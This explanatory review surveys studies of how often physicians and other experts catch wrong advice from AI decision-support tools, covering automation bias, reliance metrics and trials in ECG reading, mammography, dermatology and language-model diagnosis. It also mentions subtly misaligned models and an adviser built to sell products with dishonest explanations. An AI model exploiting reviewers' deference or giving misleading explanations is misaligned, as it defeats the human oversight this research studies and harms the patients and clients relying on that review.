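# How reliably do domain experts catch wrong advice from AI assistants?

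## What does it mean to catch wrong advice, and how is it measured?

Decision support is software that gives a professional a diagnosis, score, warning, draft or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Researchers have tested it most in medicine. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which 149 were medical. When the software is wrong, the professional must notice and overrule it. Researchers count how often this happens in several ways, and the rate they find depends on which one they use.

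One example of catching wrong advice comes from St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to go ahead, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding volume. The fluids the protocol required were wrong for her whether or not she had sepsis. This account, from Scientific American's *AI enters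 the exam room*, is largely Hart's own, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

AI safety researchers care how often people manage what Hart did, because many plans for using powerful models rely on a qualified person reviewing the output and rejecting what is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists over-reliance on AI among the things that have already harmed users and bystanders. The harder worry is a subtly misaligned model, which pursues an aim its users do not share while its output looks competent and helpful, because expert reviewers might then be the main safeguard against it.

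### Noticing, rejecting, correcting and reporting

Hart noticed that something was wrong and refused to act on it, and his patient got a better treatment. These steps can come apart.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert for one of her patients was wrong, because she thought the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She drew his blood anyway. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could have been disciplined if she turned out to be wrong. A study that recorded only her action would count her as having believed the alert.

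A reviewer can notice an AI tool's error and still fail to correct it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a worker at a London general practice who spotted false diagnoses in a patient summary generated by an AI tool called Annie. The worker began to correct them but got distracted and saved the original version. The patient was a healthy man in his twenties who had been to hospital with tonsillitis. His record now listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and he was invited to a diabetic eye screening. The error surfaced when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

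Rejecting wrong advice also differs from reaching the right answer. A physician may reject a wrong diagnosis and settle on another wrong one. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers. An early version asked people whether a claim was true or false, but in trial sessions they tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI. The researchers therefore replaced the question with a choice between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". That choice measures whether people reject bad advice, but not what they would have concluded after more research.

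Reporting wrong advice protects later patients, because a clinician who quietly works around a bad alert leaves it in place for colleagues. Hart's episode was recorded publicly, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374*. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, found that patients, rather than clinicians, are often the ones who notice wrong drug names and diagnoses in notes written by AI transcription tools, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

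### Automation bias

Alerts are only one kind of decision support. Image-reading tools mark a suspicious spot on a scan or propose a category for it, and risk scores estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate. Language-model assistants suggest diagnoses, answer questions and draft or summarise notes. Some of these outputs take much more effort to check than others. A radiologist can easily look again at a marked region, whereas checking a fluent diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one alone. Sánchez (2026) makes this comparison in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* and suggests that it may explain why AI has helped physicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that no trial has tested this.

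The idea that people rely too heavily on such aids comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what happened when automated cockpit systems took over some of the pilot's work of detecting and diagnosing problems. They named the problem automation bias, which they and their colleagues define in *Automation Bias* as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people follow the automated advice instead of seeking and weighing the evidence themselves. This leads to commission errors, where people do something wrong because the system advised it, and omission errors, where they miss something because the system did not flag it.

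One of their experiments shows both. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never would. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

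Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain these errors. The aided group still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. An aid can therefore improve average performance while creating new errors, and a study that reports only the average will miss those errors.

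Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, and the same pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose one. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust surveys in which professionals describe how carefully they check.

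Omission errors are easy to forget in medicine because there is no bad advice to point to. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service went through 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, but its result is consistent with what happened with the silent monitoring aid.

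### First answer, advice, final answer

Suppose a physician answers a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. The table labels each combination with three letters, R for right and W for wrong, in the order first answer, advice, final answer. The last column shows an invented set of 100 cases.

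| Code | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | The advice confirms a right answer | 62 |
| RRW | False override: the physician drops a right answer that the AI shared | 0 |
| RWR | The physician keeps the right answer against wrong advice | 4 |
| RWW | Harmful reversal: the physician gives up the right answer for the AI's wrong one | 4 |
| WRR | The advice corrects the physician | 14 |
| WRW | False override: the physician keeps a wrong answer against right advice | 9 |
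| WWR | The physician finds the right answer although both were wrong | 0 |
| WWW | Physician and AI share the error | 7 |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the two measures that many studies now use, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept the right answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the person adopted the right answer. With the codes standing for numbers of cases, these and three related rates are:

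- RSR = RWR ÷ (RWR + RWW)
- RAIR = WRR ÷ (WRR + WRW)
- Harmful reversal rate = RWW ÷ (RWR + RWW), which equals 1 − RSR
- False override rate = (RRW + WRW) ÷ all cases with right advice
- Catch rate = (RWR + WWR) ÷ all cases with wrong advice

In the invented set, the physician starts with 70 right answers and the AI has 85. With the AI's advice, the physician finishes with 80, and by the usual standard that gain of ten makes the tool a success. The gain consists of 14 corrections minus four cases in which the physician changed a right answer to a wrong one. Those four patients would have been better off had the physician never seen the advice. RSR is 4 out of 8, or 50%, and RAIR is 14 out of 23, or 61%. The physician wrongly overrode the AI in 9 of the 85 cases where it was right, about 11%.

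The catch rate is 4 out of 15, or 27%, far below the RSR for the same physician and cases. It is lower because it includes the seven cases where the physician and the AI were both wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI was relying on it. That is sensible for measuring the AI's influence, but it leaves out a great deal when judging review as a safeguard, because reviewers will probably miss a wrong suggestion that matches their own first impression.

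Used alone, RSR also rewards stubbornness. Someone who ignores every suggestion scores 100% on RSR and zero on RAIR. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group's RAIR was 30%, so they kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time and a wrong answer against right advice 70% of the time. They seem to have mostly stuck with their first answer whether or not the advice was right. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict, had an RSR of 69% and a RAIR of 61%, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

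Two common measures are cruder because they don't account for whether the user or the system was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. In the invented set, these are 87% and 58%. Even a measure of correct reliance can mislead if it pools right and wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was no measurable change.

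Researchers also use the term "over-reliance" in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, found three naming schemes. The oldest applies "over-reliance" to any wrong final answer that followed wrong advice, whether or not the person was right at first. Schemmer and colleagues use it only when a person who was right at first switches to a wrong answer after wrong advice. The third scheme uses "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where the AI's advice leads a person to correct a wrong answer. Two papers can therefore report over-reliance rates that measure almost unrelated things.

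### What each kind of study can show

Filling in all eight rows requires people to answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments in that review had a version that worked this way. This makes the experiments less realistic, because a clinician who opens a scan with the AI's marks already on it never commits to a first answer. Making people commit first is also one of the remedies researchers have tried against over-reliance, so an answer-first experiment may make reviewers look better than they would be at work. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowdworkers, so much of what researchers know about these measures comes from people with no expertise.

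Showing the advice from the start is closer to how people often use AI. Researchers can measure a catch rate this way, but they can't identify a harmful reversal in any single case, because they don't know what the person would have answered unaided. They can estimate the average effect by having other people, or the same people on another day, judge the same cases without AI. The eye-tracking study did this, and its drop from 71% to 39% is evidence of harm, even though we can't tell which cancers each reader would have found without AI.

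The clearest evidence that wrong advice causes wrong decisions comes from trials that assign the errors at random. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with access to a language model. Physicians were randomly assigned to receive either the model's unaltered suggestions or a version with serious errors planted in three of the six cases, so any difference between the groups beyond chance was caused by the errors. Like most such trials, it was a vignette study, in which professionals decide on written or imaged cases with no patient at risk. It could not show how often a real model would make such errors, or whether the same physicians would check the advice more carefully with a real patient.

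The drawback of planting errors is that experimenters need many more of them than occur in practice. In a much-cited mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 test cases came with a wrong suggestion, a rate that Sánchez judges far above that of systems in clinical use. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right 86% of the time but chose the test items so that it was right on exactly half.

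This distorts average accuracy the most. If half of the advice were wrong instead of 15%, the invented physician, with the same RSR, RAIR and skill on each type of case, would start with about 63 right answers in 100 and finish with 58. The tool would remove five right answers instead of adding ten, even though the physician's behaviour hadn't changed. RSR and the catch rate stay the same as long as people behave the same way at both error rates. But study participants who see an error every few cases may grow suspicious, while clinicians whose system is nearly always right may relax. If so, studies with planted errors overstate how often clinicians catch wrong advice in practice.

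An aid's effect can also change with use. Wang and Baiocchi treat the total effect at any moment as the sum of an immediate effect, which appears when a person first uses the aid, and a habituation effect, which comes from having used it before. An aid that helps at first can stop helping if users start to agree with everything it suggests or to ignore it. Many trials switch the aid on and off at random from one decision to the next, which distorts the comparison because the "unaided" decisions come from people whom the aid has already influenced. Assigning each person to always or never have the aid avoids that problem but cannot separate the two effects. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the aid at staggered times for different people. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with changing behaviour, so most published results provide little evidence about how reviewers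 perform after long use of an aid.

Field data come from people who have used a system for a long time with real patients, but the data usually don't include the right answer. A log of overrides shows when clinicians disagreed with the system, but someone still has to work out who was correct, and the log omits errors that nobody noticed. Individual clinicians also can't easily tell that a system is failing, because they see its output one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model from the software company Epic before independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations. Sánchez recounts that the researchers found it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes.

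Nearly all of this work concerns systems that err by accident. Schemmer and colleagues point out that some mistakes follow a pattern users can learn to spot, while others are random. They also note that researchers now study how people sort good advice from bad partly because AI advisers are increasingly built to serve the person they advise. Their example of an adviser with other goals is one built to sell clients the most profitable financial product. Such an adviser may not give honest explanations, and its makers have little interest in helping clients recognize bad advice. A catch rate measured on accidental errors may not hold for it.

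## How often do physicians follow wrong readings of scans, skin images and heart traces?

Scans and heart traces suit this kind of research because researchers can usually establish the right answer independently, from a biopsy, years of follow-up or a panel of specialists. They can then show physicians a wrong reading and see whether they follow it. In the main experiments, physicians reached the right answer in a fifth to a half of the cases where the software was wrong. They would have got many of those cases wrong without any software, so this range doesn't measure how often the software misled them.

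### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and many machines print their own interpretation next to the trace. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, had residents (physicians still in specialist training) read ECGs with and without that interpretation. Overall, the residents identified 48.9% of the findings correctly without it and 55.4% with it. When the computer was wrong, they were right 56.7% of the time without its interpretation and 48.3% with it, a drop that could be due to chance.

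The residents agreed with the computer's wrong findings 67.7% of the time when they saw them, but residents who had not seen the computer's reading made the same mistakes 34.6% of the time, so about half of the agreement would have happened anyway. Seeing the wrong reading raised agreement with it by 33 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only eight, so the computer seems often to have replaced one mistake with another.

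Wrong advice can also affect which treatment physicians recommend without changing how they read a test. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents the same ECG, some with a wrong computer interpretation attached. The wrong interpretation had no effect on how they read the trace. But 30% of the residents who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who read the trace as showing ischaemia (a poor blood supply), 54% of those who saw the wrong interpretation recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who didn't. Seeing the computer give the same reading as theirs may have made them confident enough to act on it. The experiment used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be different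 for others.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found the same split in a breast imaging simulation. Residents categorised breast images and chose what to do next while seeing wrong risk estimates from a language model. When they had the category right, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers conclude that residents described images independently but deferred to the model when deciding on treatment. A simpler explanation is that a risk estimate bears more directly on what to do than on what the image shows. Either way, an experiment that measures only physicians' readings can miss much of the harm.

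*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined records from routine primary care in one Swedish region. ECG software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Physicians corrected about 60% of the false diagnoses but left 36 uncorrected, and 12 patients went on to receive anticoagulant drugs inappropriately. Unlike participants in most experiments, the physicians could draw on what they knew of the patient. The 60% figure covers only false diagnoses, not rhythm disorders that the software missed.

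### Mammograms with a wrong category

The best-known figures on wrong advice come from mammography. Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, and category 2 means a finding is benign. Category 3 (probably benign) usually leads to an early repeat examination. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) normally lead to a biopsy, so a difference of one category can decide whether a woman has a biopsy.

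In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggested categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, whose journal published the study.

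| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it misled them. This part of the design is realistic, because clinicians come to trust a system in much the same way, after it has been right day after day. The radiologists might have been warier if wrong suggestions had appeared from the start. The later errors gave them plenty of chances to notice that the system had become unreliable, but when a suggestion was wrong, most of their ratings were still wrong too.

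The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists probably reflects both right suggestions raising the figures in the third column and wrong ones lowering those in the fourth. The two effects can't be separated because every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no record of how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. The fourth column also understates how often radiologists caught wrong advice, since a radiologist who rejected the suggested category but chose a different wrong one counts as a failure. The figure for the very experienced group is based on only five people and 60 ratings.

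The direction of the error also mattered. Inexperienced radiologists followed the suggested category more than the others did when it was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. A category that is too high means needless biopsies and worry, while one that is too low can delay cancer treatment.

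Ratings alone can't show whether a radiologist who changed an answer looked again or gave in to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked residents for their reasons. When they changed a category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Becoming more confident because the AI agrees does not involve checking its advice. These answers are weak evidence, though, because people describe their own checking poorly, as the pilots with the false engine-fire message did.

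### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Older mammography software, called computer-aided detection, marks suspicious areas and leaves the reader to interpret them. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without these marks, and the marks made no measurable difference to their average performance. But the software missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

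In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the set with the software's marks and recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% in the trial. To find out whether the difficulty of the cases explained the lower rate, the researchers showed the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers.

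Readers with the software recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46% for readers without it. For cancers where the software had marked only the wrong places, the rates were 53% and 66%. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on film, in the opinion of six senior readers. Excluding those cancers, the rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

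The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group without the software may have been more inclined to recall women. It also recalled more of the cancers that the software marked correctly (90% against 81%) and cleared slightly fewer healthy women (86% against 90%), although neither difference was statistically significant. This tendency could explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not most of it.

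Some of the readers did not notice that the software was doing badly. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five had found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers had learned to treat an unmarked film as an all-clear. In earlier tests the software had found around 90% of cancers but had also placed an average of about two marks on each case, most of them on nothing important, so the absence of marks was more informative than their presence. Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have seen the abnormality and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. This habit is reasonable as long as the software rarely misses anything.

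The newer eye-tracking study of British screening readers avoids the main weakness of this comparison, because the same people read the same cases with and without AI. With AI, they also found far fewer of the cancers that it had missed. Sánchez adds that the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which fits the idea that they searched the image differently and didn't merely reinterpret what they had found.

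### Skin images

Dermatology studies have found evidence that people both follow faulty advice and ignore good advice. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a neural network to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries online, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants diagnosed each image, saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

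In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers rearranged the network's probabilities for two images in each test so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first. Participants' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% with the genuine output and fell by a median of 6.3% with the altered output. The drop occurred in every experience group.

In the main experiment, experts whose first diagnosis differed from the network's top-ranked one switched 29.8% of the time when they were confident and 53.9% when they were not. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. Participants of all levels usually kept their own diagnosis only if the network had ranked it second or third. This suggests that a wrong output is harder to reject when it gives the true diagnosis almost no chance than when it ranks it second, even though the first is the worse mistake.

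Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found far less deference. Their participants were 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, recruited mostly through the German professional association. They judged 24 images of skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider again. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and set it to be wrong on five of the images.

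When the AI's advice was wrong, the dermatologists kept 487 of their 569 initially right answers, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%. On its own, this result would be among the most reassuring in the literature.

The dermatologists also usually ignored the AI when it was right. After right advice, they corrected 139 of 1,384 first answers that had been wrong or undecided, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10.0%. After wrong advice, they abandoned 14.4% of their right answers, so by this count they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. On a finer measure, how far they moved the slider, they shifted very slightly more towards right advice. The high RSR seems to come mostly from dermatologists sticking with their first answers.

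The dermatologists also failed to catch most of the wrong advice. In the published counts, which cover 1,115 judgements made with wrong advice, they were right 51.0% of the time before seeing the advice and 43.9% afterwards. In nearly half of these cases they were wrong both before and after, and RSR leaves those cases out. The scoring was strict because it counted any slider position near the middle as wrong, so some of these "wrong" answers were expressions of doubt. Over the whole test, the AI improved accuracy by one percentage point.

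The dermatologists may have been more willing to disregard the AI because it gave no reasons for its verdicts and they knew beforehand that about one in five would be wrong. Their study is separate from a simulation, also with 223 participants, that Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cite in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In that simulation, correct AI support made healthcare professionals ten times as likely to reach an accurate decision, an effect not seen among the dermatologists.

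### Second readers who check an AI

In many breast-screening programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, so physicians regularly check someone else's reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to compare how radiologists treat an AI and a colleague. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system made first readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then reviewed the cases and could see the first reader's marks. The study randomised whether each first reading came from the AI or a human, and whether the second reader knew which.

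When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a human. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew which of the two had made the first reading. This is evidence against the view that physicians defer to machines by default. However, the radiologists had prepared by practising on ten cases and reading a summary of the AI's performance and common failures. One of the paper's authors also works for the company that makes the AI.

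Most of the extra corrections were of false alarms, which the AI had produced in large numbers. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms over large benign calcium deposits, 46% of those over very small ones, and only 21% of those over benign masses. Errors are harder to catch when they resemble a sensible reading, and a benign mass can look much like a cancer, while a large calcium deposit is usually easy to recognise as harmless.

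The second reader raised sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, from 84.3% to 90.7% after a human first reading, but only from 83.6% to 85.2% after an AI first reading. The numbers are small, but the second readers seem to have found few of the cancers that the AI had overlooked, even though they overruled many of its false alarms. This resembles what happened with unmarked films in 2004.

The extra scrutiny may not come from distrust of AI as such. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and the advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. The radiologists in the double-reading study may instead have been reacting to the frequent false alarms of the particular AI they used.

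### Why the rates differ so much

The next table compares the main results. The third column gives the share of cases in which physicians reached the right answer despite wrong advice. For the skin-cancer experiment with sabotaged output, it gives the change in accuracy instead.

| Source | Readers and task | Right despite wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Residents reading ECGs | 48.3% | 56.7% without the computer's reading |
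| *Erroneous computer-based interpretations* | Swedish primary-care physicians, false rhythm diagnoses | About 60% | None |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists choosing mammogram categories | 19.8% to 45.5%, by experience | 79.7% to 82.3% with right suggestions |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 39 screening readers, unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% for other readers without the software |
| Eye-tracking study in Sánchez | 10 screening readers, cancers the AI missed | 39% | 71% for the same readers without AI |
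| Tschandl and colleagues | 155 participants diagnosing skin lesions | Median fall of 6.3% | Their own first answers |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists judging skin lesions | 43.9% | 51.0% before they saw the advice |
| Sossavi and colleagues | 4 second readers, wrong first readings by AI or human | 48% | None |

Some of the variation reflects how hard the cases were. The dermatologists who ignored the AI and the very experienced radiologists who often followed it were both right in about 45% of cases, but the dermatologists had been wrong on nearly half of theirs before they saw any advice. Comparing these results with unaided performance is therefore more informative than reading the third column alone. With wrong advice, the residents reading ECGs and the dermatologists got about 85% as many answers right as they did without it, while the screening readers whose software had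 missed a cancer got only about half as many.

That difference probably has to do with the kind of error. A physician can disagree with a wrong diagnosis but has no reason to look again when a mark is missing. Study design may also contribute. Both skin-image experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them, while readers with detection software recorded only one decision. But the residents in the ECG experiment had the computer's reading from the start and lost little more than the dermatologists did, so committing first can't be the whole explanation.

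The results also depend on which answers physicians can choose from. Moving a mammogram up or down one category to match the system's suggestion is a small change, and radiologists often differ by that much among themselves, whereas changing a lesion from benign to malignant is a much bigger step. This may partly explain why the mammogram categories produced the lowest figures for wrong suggestions.

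Finally, the physicians had different reasons to trust the software. The radiologists rating mammograms had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and the readers using detection software knew it from a trial in which it had found most of the cancers. The dermatologists had been told to expect an error in one of every five cases. None of these experiments varied only the software's track record, so they can't show how much of the difference in results is due to it.

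## Do physicians catch errors in text written by language models?

In most of the experiments with planted errors, clinicians accepted between half and two-thirds of the wrong text. Physicians checking text first have to find the error, whereas a program that reads scans usually gives them a single answer to accept or reject.

### Why errors in prose are hard to find

In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw one suggested category per case. A language model asked about a patient may write several paragraphs, with a likely diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, alternatives, further tests and a drug with its dose. Most of this can be right while one statement is wrong. Rejecting the whole text would discard the correct part too, so a careful reader has to check each claim.

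Checking the claims in a reply takes time. Suppose a reply makes 20 claims, one of them false, and a physician has time to check five. If the physician picks the five at random, the chance of checking the false one is one in four. Physicians can improve on this by checking the claims that matter most or look least likely, but they will still tend to miss errors in claims that look routine.

Checking the claims in a reply doesn't reveal omissions. If a reply about a sick child leaves out the dangerous diagnosis, every sentence in it may still be true. To notice the omission, the physician has to work out independently what the reply should contain, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save. The cancers that mammography software left unmarked posed the same problem.

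People who find one error may not look for others. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, asked what they would do after discovering one fabricated reference in AI-generated text. Of the respondents, 54.2% said they would keep using the text, and only 26.5% said they would verify everything else in it. The question concerned research writing, where the stakes are lower than in patient care, and respondents were only stating their intentions.

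Many people suspect that fluent writing makes errors harder to catch, because a language model can write just as confidently when it is wrong. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly, by presenting the same error in polished and in clumsy wording. Readers also can't reliably identify AI-written text by its style. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read 60 research abstracts and recognised the AI-written ones 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. All the abstracts described real studies, so the experiment did not test whether urologists could find errors.

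### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), the trial of 44 physicians described earlier, is the most direct test of how wrong text affects diagnosis. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations they offered to half of the participants. The physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

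Each physician had 75 minutes for the six cases and could consult conventional reference sources and the recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which participants had the altered version. Their main measure, diagnostic reasoning, covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
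|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages differ by 11.6 and 14.4 points, and the researchers' statistical adjustment makes both gaps larger. With or without the adjustment, the gaps were probably wider in the altered cases, because these figures appear to average over all six cases. If the physicians who were offered flawed advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, their overall figure of 76.1% means they named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered ones.

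That 62% is only a rough catch rate, partly because some physicians never read the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial compares physicians offered flawed advice with physicians offered sound advice, whether or not they read it, so the flawed advice probably had a larger effect on those who did.

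The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so the gap in scores could reflect harm from flawed advice, benefit from good advice, or both. If the physicians given flawed advice would have scored 73% on their own, that advice did them no harm overall, and the whole gap came from the other group's good advice. If they would have scored 85% on their own, the good advice added nothing and the whole gap is harm. In the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a larger gap counts as a sign of stronger automation bias, though part of it may be the missing benefit of good advice.

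An earlier trial did include physicians without a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with a language model, and gave them an hour for up to six cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan that little, most of the gap between their two groups came from the harm done by wrong advice.

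Training in AI may have helped the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial get more from the language model. All of them had been trained, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help more when their users have had such training. In the earlier trial, the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources, so the physicians who could consult it had plenty of good advice available. They made little use of that advice, like the dermatologists who mostly ignored correct ratings of skin lesions.

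The comparison with unaltered advice is still useful for judging review as a safeguard. If the physicians had corrected every planted error, the two groups would have scored about the same. The gap shows that their review did not make up for the errors, whether because they believed the wrong advice or because they rejected it but had no better answer.

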